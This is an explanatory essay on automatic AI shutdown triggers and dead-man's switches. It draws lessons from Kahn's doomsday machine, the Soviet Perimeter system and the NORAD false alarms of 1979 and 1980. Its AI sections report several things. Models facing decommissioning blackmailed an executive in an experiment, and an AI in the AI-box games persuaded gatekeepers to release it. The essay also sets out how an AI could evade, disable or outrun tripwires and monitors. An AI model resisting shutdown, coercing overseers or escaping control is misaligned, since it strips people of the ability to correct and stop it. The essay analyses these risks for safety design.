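# How automatic shutdown triggers against AI can fail, and what Cold War retaliation systems teach about them

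## How an automatic shutdown is meant to deter an AI, and the ways it can fail

An automatic shutdown trigger stops an AI system when a set condition holds, without waiting for a person to decide. It is one kind of kill switch, which is any means of stopping an AI system quickly, whether a person or a machine sets it off. Kill switches are mainly meant to guard against misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A trigger can limit the damage from such a system, and it might also deter the system from misbehaving. Stuart Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, suggested that the risk of being caught and then presumably terminated would push an AI towards friendlier behaviour.

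Factories and power stations have had automatic shutdowns for decades, but those shutdowns aren't meant to deter anything. The closest precedent for an automatic response that also serves as a threat is nuclear retaliation, and Cold War strategists worked out most of the reasoning behind it.

For example, a data center might house one large AI model. A monitor (a program, often itself an AI model, that reviews what an AI system does and raises alerts) reads the record of the large model's actions. If the monitor reports that the model is trying to copy itself to outside computers, a relay opens the breakers and cuts the power without waiting for human approval.

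### Threats that hurt both sides

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would leave the actor worse off. It works only if the actor believes the threat, which is harder when carrying it out would also hurt the one who makes it. Thomas Schelling began "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, with an American example. No one doubted that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia if France were attacked. The French knew that a president might hesitate because Russia could strike back.

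The owner of the data center faces a milder version of the same problem. Cutting power to the company's best model costs money every minute and hurts the customers who rely on it. Armstrong warned that an AI could become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off. A model that could predict this reluctance would have reason to doubt any warning that a manager will shut it down.

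Schelling's answer was for the threatener to give up the choice of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy can no longer count on a retreat. In the same way, a government must put itself in a position where it "cannot fail to react", or where backing down would do it too much harm to contemplate. The losses it would suffer by carrying out the threat then hardly matter, because an enemy that understands the arrangement and controls its own actions will not test the threat. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), list reducing one's own freedom of action as one of three ways to make a threat credible, along with changing the later payoffs and manipulating risk.

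The RAND strategist Herman Kahn took this reasoning to its extreme in 1960, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would be buried deep underground and connected to a computer that received data from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Barring such things as coding errors, Kahn wrote, this would seem to be the ideal deterrent against direct attack. A Soviet leader could not hope that Washington would back down, because the device would go off without anyone in Washington deciding to use it.

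Kahn meant the machine as a caricature and rejected it as "not sufficiently controllable." If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, and too automatically for any human to intervene. He also rejected a version operated by people, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over the world. According to a Hudson Institute outline of his work, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. It is hard to make a deterrent both inexorable and controllable, whether in a data center or a missile force.

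### Taking the person out of the decision

Designers accept that loss of control to get a response that is fast, that nobody can talk or frighten them out of, or that still works after the people in charge are gone.

Speed matters because AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, can act faster than their owners can follow. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, describes an agent that liquidates a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. People also hesitate even when they have time and a clear duty to act. Perez cites an aviation study in which pilots abandoned the landing in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, although the rules require it.

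The evidence on persuasion is older. Armstrong recounts experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI confined to a text channel, and volunteers played gatekeepers who would receive $10 if they kept it in. Yudkowsky persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts. Five games with such small stakes are weak evidence of how often this would happen, but they do show that argument alone can persuade a human gatekeeper. Threats work on people too. Perez reports an Anthropic experiment in which leading models, placed in a simulated company and faced with decommissioning, blackmailed the responsible executive in 79 to 96 percent of runs. The situation was artificial, and models often suspect that they are being tested. Still, a relay can't be blackmailed as a person can, because it has no secrets.

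There may also be nobody left to give the order. Schelling describes a 1949 Norwegian directive that required officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government told them to, and to treat any order to stop issued in the government's name as false. Every Swiss soldier received much the same order in April 1940. Schelling thought such rules were mostly meant for discipline and morale, but noted that they could also make resistance more credible and could be quite dangerous. An AI company could reach this position without a war if its operators were locked out of their own accounts.

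The designer of an automatic shutdown gives up the chance to reconsider. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that commitments AI systems carry out by themselves help parties trust each other, but can also prevent recourse when the stakes are high and enable extortion and brinkmanship.

### The four parts of a trigger

Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017), training material on the process industry's safety standard, divides an automatic shutdown system into sensors that detect a problem, logic solvers that determine the response, and final elements that carry it out. A trigger that also serves as a threat needs a fourth part, the power to block the trigger and to restart afterwards.

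In the data center, the monitor is the sensor. It detects log entries that look like copying rather than an escape itself, so it can raise a false alarm or miss a real escape.

The rule turns what the sensor reports into a decision. It might require a single alert, two alerts within a minute, or a certain level of confidence. Kahn's machine had a threshold of five bombs, which would keep a single accidental explosion from ending the world but would also leave an attack with four bombs unanswered.

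The relay and its breakers carry out the shutdown, and their design must account for the effects of a sudden stop. A chemical plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Perez explains that an abrupt halt there can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so plants shut down in a fixed order. Cutting power to an AI model is less violent, but the model may already have scheduled tasks and sent instructions to other machines, and those continue after it loses power.

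The last two parts are the override, which is the power to block or cancel the automatic response, and the reset, which is the power to restart the system and re-arm the trigger after a trip. A sensible owner wants both because sensors make mistakes. But Schelling's argument implies that an override can weaken deterrence. He wrote that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone thought he saw an option that the government had failed to dispose of. An override is such an option, because a model that could persuade the person holding it would not need to defeat the relay.

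### Acting on a signal and acting on silence

The data center's trigger is a tripwire, a rule that automatically starts a shutdown or other response when it detects a stated condition. Military strategists used the word for the American troops in Europe, who were too few to stop the Soviet army but numerous enough that their defeat would pull the United States into the war. The term entered AI safety through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom's tripwire tests a system without its knowledge and shuts it down if it crosses some boundary. The test can look at the system's behaviour, its abilities or the content of its internal processes. Policy writers also use the word in another sense. In work from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a tripwire is a level of AI capability at which a developer promises to take certain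 precautions, whether or not an automatic switch is involved.

A tripwire that operates on an AI "without its knowledge", in Bostrom's phrase, can catch the AI but cannot deter it. Telling the AI about the trigger makes deterrence possible, but also gives the AI part of what it would need to evade the trigger. Armstrong saw the same limit in "honeypots", tempting resources placed where a system must not go. He considered them important tests during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognize the trap. Disclosing the trigger also helps only if the AI weighs consequences in the way deterrence assumes, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that a powerful system already outside human control would do so.

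A dead-man's switch acts when an expected signal from a person stops arriving. Suppose the data center's operator has to enter a code every hour, and the breakers open if an hour passes without one. They open whether the operator is dead, locked out or unwilling to type, so nothing has to detect an escape. Such a switch becomes a dead-hand mechanism when its owner uses it to threaten a response that does not depend on the survival of the people who would have ordered it. The Soviet Perimeter system is the famous example.

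If a construction crew cuts the cable that runs to the relay, no alert can get through in the tripwire version, so the power stays on and the model runs unguarded, perhaps without anyone noticing. In the dead-man's version, the codes stop arriving and the breakers open within the hour, although the model has done nothing wrong.

A dead-man's switch is the safer choice against an AI that can cut wires, but it also triggers a shutdown whenever someone accidentally digs through a cable. Process plants often accept this tradeoff. In a common arrangement that Perez describes, loss of power or signal drives the plant towards its safe state. A data center could likewise wire its tripwire so that a dead line counts as an alarm. But an AI that has learned the operator's code, or has frightened the operator into typing it, can still prevent the shutdown indefinitely.

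Software teams face the same choice on a small scale. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that when someone shuts down an agent that coordinates others, it should signal its sub-agents to shut down too. In case the signal doesn't arrive, the paper also recommends a time limit on each agent, so that an orphaned one stops by itself.

### Four ways to fail

A false trip is a shutdown triggered by a fault or a false alarm. For example, a monitor might mistake a routine backup for an escape attempt and shut down the data center. Fear of false trips can also cause harm. Perez writes that Washington's transit authority long avoided publicizing the stop buttons on its escalators, because pranksters might press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

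In a missed trip, the danger is real but the response never starts. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that the builders of a tripwire have to guess in advance which signs of danger matter and how to detect them, which is harder if the AI is trying to stay hidden. A tripwire can also miss an AI that isn't trying to hide. Perez describes an ordinary assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step would justify a stop. Similarly, a data center rule triggered by one large transfer would miss a model that leaked out in small pieces over a month. A lower threshold would catch more of these leaks, but it would also cause more false alarms from backups.

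An AI or a person can also disable or bypass a trigger that would otherwise have worked. Conitzer argues that if a shutdown depends on an AI becoming too capable, the AI may be capable enough to prevent it by the time it crosses the line. A bypassed trigger still fires but doesn't stop the AI. For example, the breakers may open on schedule when a copy of the model is already running in another building. An engineer woken by false trips three nights in a row may well switch the monitor off.

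Capture by insiders means that the people who can override or reset the trigger use it for their own ends. Kahn had the same worry, on a larger scale, about the few individuals. An executive could block a shutdown to keep a profitable model running, or threaten one to make customers comply. Outsiders can also gain an insider's power. In one real deployment that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

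### Retaliation is final and a shutdown often is not

The nuclear comparison has a major limit, because operators can often restart computers after a shutdown, whereas nobody can undo a retaliatory strike. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company, unable to sort its users by nationality, withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and the public model was available worldwide again on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter against the weakness that prompted the order. People made the decision to withdraw the models, not an automatic trigger, but the episode shows that even a very large shutdown can last less than three weeks.

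This makes the case for automation much stronger. An owner who can reverse a mistaken shutdown can set a far more sensitive rule than any nuclear power would dare to. The threat is also easier to believe, because carrying it out hurts the owner less.

A restart does not repair everything. Perez imagines a misaligned agent that diverts electricity to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not bring the plants back, and their capacity takes days to return. A reversible shutdown is also a lighter punishment, because an AI that expects its owners to switch it back on has less to lose. The owners, in turn, are tempted to restart it without fixing the problem. Bostrom warned that a project gains no safety from a tripwire if impatient managers simply turn the system back on, or first make a token change so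 that the tripwire will not trip next time.

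## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership was dead

The closest known system to Kahn's machine was the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which some people called *Mertvaya Ruka*, the Dead Hand. If the leaders in Moscow were dead, it would have let a few officers in a bunker retaliate by launching rockets that radioed firing orders to nuclear missiles across the country. The Soviet government never told the United States about it during the Cold War. The people who worked on Perimeter disagree about whether the officers or the machinery would have made the final decision, and most of the evidence comes from interviews they gave years later.

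### Why Soviet planners wanted it

David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders had come to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order a missile launch. The United States encouraged this fear. In 1980 President Carter signed PD-59, a secret directive that made the Soviet political leadership a target, and Hoffman says the Pentagon deliberately leaked this part.

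In December 1983 the United States installed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Hoffman says the Kremlin feared they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Thompson (2009), in the Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, puts the time between radar detection and impact at 10 to 15 minutes. Either way, there would be very little time to wake a head of state, explain the situation and get a decision.

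Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, was interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said the Pershing missiles lacked the range to reach most Soviet missile sites, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. His department considered the early 1980s a pre-war period and organized night shifts so that someone was always on duty.

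Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that geography made matters worse because the Soviet Union had no forward radars to give its leaders several minutes to decide, and that adding satellites did not help much. Retaliation required only a fraction of the arsenal. Podvig cites one Soviet document in which about 15 percent of mobile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. But the surviving launchers would be useless if no order reached them.

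The United States had the same problem and relied more on people to solve it. Presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, and for three decades the military always had a command plane in the air from which officers could order a launch. Blair (2014) writes that such delegation was unacceptable in the Soviet Union's centralized political culture, so the Soviets dug deep bunkers and automated instead.

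### From activation to launch

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, gave one of the first public descriptions of Perimeter in a New York Times article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had corroborated key details. Later accounts by Thompson and Hoffman draw on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel and communications expert who worked on Perimeter in 1984, its last year of development. Thompson spoke to Yarynich directly, and Hoffman identified Yarynich in his book as someone who had worked on the system.

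Perimeter stayed off in peacetime. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the highest military body, would set up a conference call with the country's leaders. According to Podvig, they could then agree to send a "preliminary command". This removed the block that physically prevents the missile forces from carrying out a launch order in peacetime, but did not itself launch anything. It also authorized a reserve command post to issue the launch order if certain conditions held. Blair describes what seems to be the same step from the receiving end, as a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff that contained part of the unlock codes.

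Once Perimeter was on, its sensors monitored for the light, shaking, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected a strike, the system checked whether it still had a connection to the General Staff. In Thompson's description, if the lines stayed open and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone in authority was alive to give orders. If the lines were down, authority to launch passed to whoever was in the bunker.

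Hoffman describes the bunker as a concrete globe deep underground, with three or four duty officers inside. They had a checklist with three questions: whether the system was on, whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three answers were yes, they could launch.

Their order would go by low-frequency radio to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, which carried transmitters instead of warheads. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets would pass over the missile fields and signal the missiles below to launch without any action by their crews.

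Soviet forces rehearsed the whole launch sequence on November 13, 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, which took off for a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual. Perimeter went on combat duty the next year. The exercise showed that the radio links worked, but an outside observer could not have learned from it whether a person or a sensor would give the order in a real war.

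### How much of the decision was automatic

Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general, made the strongest claim that the system was fully automatic. He had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces and responsible for their control systems. In December 1992 he told Hines and colleagues that a system already in place would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centers were gone. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button.

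Nine months later Viktor Surikov, an engineer with more than 30 years in missile work, told the same researchers that he and his subordinates had designed exactly this trigger. The director of his institute and the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry approved the design. Then Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized", according to the interview summary in Hines and colleagues.

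Korobushin said the machine could act alone, but Surikov, its designer, said Korobushin was the one who stopped it. Both interviews survive only as summaries from notes. Korobushin may have been describing a design he had reviewed, or the note-taker may have confused two systems. Korobushin may also have known of a later version that Surikov did not.

Other witnesses also disagreed. Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on doctrine to the Chief of the General Staff, said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and halted development. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) reports that fellow generals considered him perhaps the most credible authority on how the General Staff's strategy evolved. But *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes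 that several of the officials interviewed said the automatic trigger had been deployed, for use only in a crisis.

Yarynich sided with Danilevich. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes his assignment as perfecting a troubled, "partially automatic" system. He told Thompson that Soviet engineers had designed several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command had rejected them all. He said that if there were explosions and all communications were broken, the people in the bunker "can" launch, and he asked Thompson to underline "can".

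The best evidence on whether Perimeter had an automatic trigger is an internal Central Committee paper from 1985 by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's military industry department. Podvig (2006) published part of it in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. Belyakov complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received adequate attention, and an official in his position would probably not have lobbied for something that already existed. He was also writing for colleagues, without the motives to impress or to protect a reputation that could color an interview with a foreigner decades later. The paper can't rule out changes after 1985, but it is evidence against the claim that Perimeter entered service that year with a working automatic trigger.

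Blair's account falls in between. He wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic, which makes the crew sound more like technicians than decision-makers. Podvig replied, in the comments under his 2006 post, that missiles could indeed leave their silos without help from local crews, but that Blair had confused this with a machine deciding to start the launch.

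This probably explains much of the disagreement. Perimeter automated the delivery of the order so thoroughly that a witness could honestly say nobody in the missile fields had to push a button. The decision to send the order seems to have stayed with people, at least in the Soviet period, though Podvig considers it unknown how much freedom they had.

### Four ways Perimeter could have failed

When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off, he replied that the system was not switched on. That is reassuring in ordinary times, but much less so in a crisis, when the system would be on and everyone would be expecting an attack. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis.

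Perimeter's main protection against a false trip was that it needed two kinds of evidence. An earthquake might set off the seismic sensors but would be unlikely to cut every line to the General Staff as well. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow could do both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. An accidental launch by one American submarine could have looked a lot like the start of a war to the officers inside the bunker.

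Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single detonation, presumably because they would have assumed it was an accident. Officers who had lost contact with everyone would have had far less information for deciding whether to hold back. RAND identifies three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, one of which is the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack.

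Perimeter could also have failed to retaliate after a real attack, because somebody had to switch it on first. A Pershing missile arriving in six minutes might have killed the leaders while they were still joining the conference call. The equipment could fail too, and the radio stations were more vulnerable than the command rockets. Korobushin said the rockets' silos could withstand pressures of 3,412 pounds per square inch, more than twice his figure for ordinary missile silos. In a later article, which a reader quoted under Podvig's post, Blair wrote that the radio stations near Moscow had grown vulnerable over 20 years and that a newer site, Kosvinsky, had restored Russia's confidence that it could retaliate.

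The crew could also have refused. Thompson asked Yarynich, who had spent decades in the missile forces and helped build the system, what he would do if he were alone in the bunker. Yarynich could not say whether he would push the button. Thompson suspected that most officers would push it. Soldiers learn to follow checklists, and they would be following this one when everything suggested that their country had just been destroyed.

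Perimeter left very few people able to refuse a launch. An ordinary launch order would pass through many officers, any of whom might hesitate. The command rockets bypassed all of them, so the three or four people in the globe were the last who could refuse. An automatic shutdown with one human check left in it puts someone in the same kind of position. That person may have to decide alone, with poor information, and after the system has already shown which answer is expected.

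Accounts differ on who could switch Perimeter on. Hoffman says the Soviet leader could. Blair says the General Staff activated it in the 1984 exercise. Podvig writes that the preliminary command had to come from the national command authority, which probably meant the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff together. They would have used terminals such as the briefcase that later accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev. Podvig is almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

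Blair doubted, however, that the hardware enforced these rules. He wrote in 1993 that the Russian and American militaries held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack and, contrary to common belief, did not have to get them from their presidents. If so, the political leaders' control over activation depended on the generals' obedience. Nobody has reported an attempt to misuse Perimeter.

### Why Moscow kept it secret

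A secret doomsday machine can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Stanley Kubrick made this point in his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, and the Soviet Union made the mistake with Perimeter. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of the system. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when it was built.

Washington had deliberately let Moscow know that it was targeting the Soviet leadership. Moscow built a system to make such an attack pointless but, almost perversely, hid it from the people planning the attack. The Americans, by contrast, told the Soviets about their airborne command post.

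At least one Soviet official, Belyakov, saw the problem. His 1985 proposal for a fully automatic system included the parenthetical "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig adds that one version discussed in the 1980s would have alerted the enemy when the automatic mode was switched on, but that the idea lacked enough support among the leadership.

Hoffman guesses that the Soviets kept Perimeter secret because they feared the Americans would find and target it, though he admits he has no proof. Thompson also gives this as a partial reason. It is plausible, since parts of the system were vulnerable. Telling an AI about a tripwire carries the same risk. But the Soviets could have announced that Perimeter existed without revealing its locations or codes.

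An announcement might not have worked anyway. Podvig notes that Americans were very skeptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. They might have dismissed a claim about automatic retaliation as propaganda, or seen it as further proof of aggressive intentions.

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to deter the Soviet leadership itself. A leader who sees an ambiguous radar warning and believes he must launch within ten minutes or lose the chance is under terrible pressure to do so. If he knows that his forces will strike back even after his death, he can switch on Perimeter and wait. If the warning turns out to be a flock of geese, the system stands down. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists."

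If this was the purpose, secrecy did much less harm, because the people who had to know about the system were in Moscow. That purpose also matches Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, in which leaders would send the preliminary command after an alarm and then wait for explosions before ordering a launch. Explosions on your own territory are far easier to confirm than a distant launch, as the satellite false alarm of September 1983 showed more than a year before Perimeter entered service.

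But there are good reasons to doubt that calming the leadership was the main purpose. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov were speaking a quarter of a century later, and Yarynich was proud of his work. Korobushin said his control systems were mainly meant to allow a launch as soon as sensors detected an American attack. Blair also says the Soviets adopted a policy of launching on warning, although Podvig disputes that they relied on it.

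The argument also works only if the leaders trusted the system. Surikov said that the truly knowledgeable leaders did not believe Soviet forces could absorb an attack and then respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first. Perimeter would not have reassured leaders with that view very much.

The Soviets most likely built Perimeter because they feared an attack would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. Any leader who trusted the system probably also benefited from feeling less pressure to launch early. An automatic shutdown could similarly give a company's managers time to investigate an ambiguous alarm, but only if they trust it to stop an AI that really does try to escape.

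### Perimeter since 1993 and the proposal for an American version

When Blair's article appeared, The Independent reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but not impossible. By 2009 Thompson had little doubt that the system had survived, and he said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it was "still in place", though on lower alert. Podvig told him it was now "just another cog in the machine".

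Russian officers have since said much the same in public. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and the force's former chief of staff, said it was working and had even been improved. Peck, in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, suggested that the system might be back and deadlier than ever after Washington announced its withdrawal from the 1987 treaty that had eliminated the Pershings. None of these remarks settles whether a crew still makes the decision.

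Russia's stated doctrine has changed too. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response once there is reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia, before any warhead lands, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig warns that such statements may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. He sees no change in the geography that made the Soviets wait for explosions, and suspects that the basic procedure is still the same.

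The Dead Hand finally became an open threat in July 2025, during an online exchange of insults between Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president. Medvedev, by then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Trump how dangerous the system could be. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to Medvedev's statements. Medvedev gave no details of the system or its status. Such a threat can frighten people, but an opponent can't learn from it what would set the system off, which is what they most need to know to avoid triggering it.

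In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, called for an American version of Perimeter in "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'," published on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack and direct the response, following decisions the president had made in advance.

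Lowther and McGiffin started from the same shortage of time that had worried the Kremlin in 1983, but they wanted a system fast enough to respond within the warning time. Perimeter instead waited for nuclear explosions and for silence from the General Staff, and then left the decision to a crew. The proposed system would have to depend on the kind of sensor data that has produced false alarms before, and there would be few if any real nuclear attacks to train it on. The United States also has less need for such speed, because its missile submarines at sea can retaliate even if an attack destroys every silo and bomber. Someone must still send the submarines the order, but the airborne command posts and delegated authority of the Cold War provided for that without an automatic decision.

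Luke O'Brien replied on the same website that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in September 2019 that he had read the original article and his immediate answer was no. He was promoting AI across the armed forces, but said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

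## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

A dead hand fast enough to respond within the warning time would have to rely on the warning system. In the years just before Perimeter entered service, American and Soviet warning systems both reported attacks that were not happening. The American alarms are unusually well documented because Congress investigated them and the Pentagon has since released many of its memos. The evidence for the best-known Soviet alarm, in September 1983, comes mostly from the account of the officer who handled it.

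### How American officers sorted alarms

NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, watched for missiles from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines just after launch, and radars tracked the missiles some minutes later. NORAD's computers combined the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup command post in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received some satellite and radar data directly, so their officers could compare it with NORAD's results.

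When a warning appeared, the duty officers held a conference call known as a missile display conference. If the threat seemed possible, they moved up to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders and started protective steps such as readying command planes for takeoff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, records 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about seven a day. Officers held another 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

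In two of the four conferences, the sensors had detected something real. According to a White House memo (1979), a radar reported a launch with "high confidence" in October 1979 when it was tracking space debris falling to Earth. In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training, and one at first looked as if it might be heading for the United States. The other two conferences, in November 1979 and on June 3, 1980, came from false data inside NORAD's equipment.

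*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, lists a fifth conference on June 6, 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says the alarm stayed below that level. Equipment faults were also harder to count than sensor detections. NORAD spokesmen guessed that these faults produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

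### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

At 10:50 a.m. Eastern time on November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays and went out automatically to the other command posts. In a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. A later document collection from the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records, gives the total as 1,400 missiles.

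Ten fighters took off from Oregon, Michigan and British Columbia. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without the president. In Britain, according to letters from the Ministry of Defence (1979), the air force ordered some Phantom crews into their cockpits but found the fault before the crews got in.

The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack, and officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that this contradicted the warning. The radar station at Fylingdales in England also had clear screens and an open voice line to NORAD. Brown wrote that the conference dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the false data lasted three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was underway.

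According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software with a simulated attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. This corrects the usual story, repeated in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, that a technician put the wrong tape into the computer. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, General Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

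NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test center.

Accounts of how the forces responded have also become more dramatic. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. In a top-secret memo, Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but making this up in such a memo would have been risky.

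Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, tells a more famous story in his memoirs. In his account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning and heard that 250 missiles were coming. In a second call, he heard that the number was 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blames exercise tapes, which caused the November 1979 alarm, but that alarm happened in mid-morning. Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 3, 1980, when there was an alarm in the middle of the night. Gates's version probably combines the two alarms.

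Brown assured Carter that new rules had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Less than four months later, test data twice entered the system as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar computer mistook a simulated target for a real one on March 5. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test that NORAD had announced to everyone involved 72 hours in advance. Officers caught both errors immediately, and no forces moved.

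### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On May 28, screens at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while screens in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. A longer alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, when Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Pavel Podvig, 2023) reconstructs what followed, though the documents differ on some details.

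Within about two minutes, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard. Minutes later the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already hit. The officers reading this had good reason to doubt it.

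The duty officer at the Pentagon called a display conference at 2:39. NORAD judged the data false a minute later, yet at 2:49 the Pentagon officer moved up to a threat assessment conference, which led the Pacific Command to send up its airborne command post. The conference ended at 2:57, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later. The Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'* reported that week that the alert had lasted three minutes.

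Hart and Goldwater list three reasons officers doubted the warning within minutes: the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were getting different numbers. But NORAD could not see what it was sending out, because its own screens received the data by another route and never showed the false numbers.

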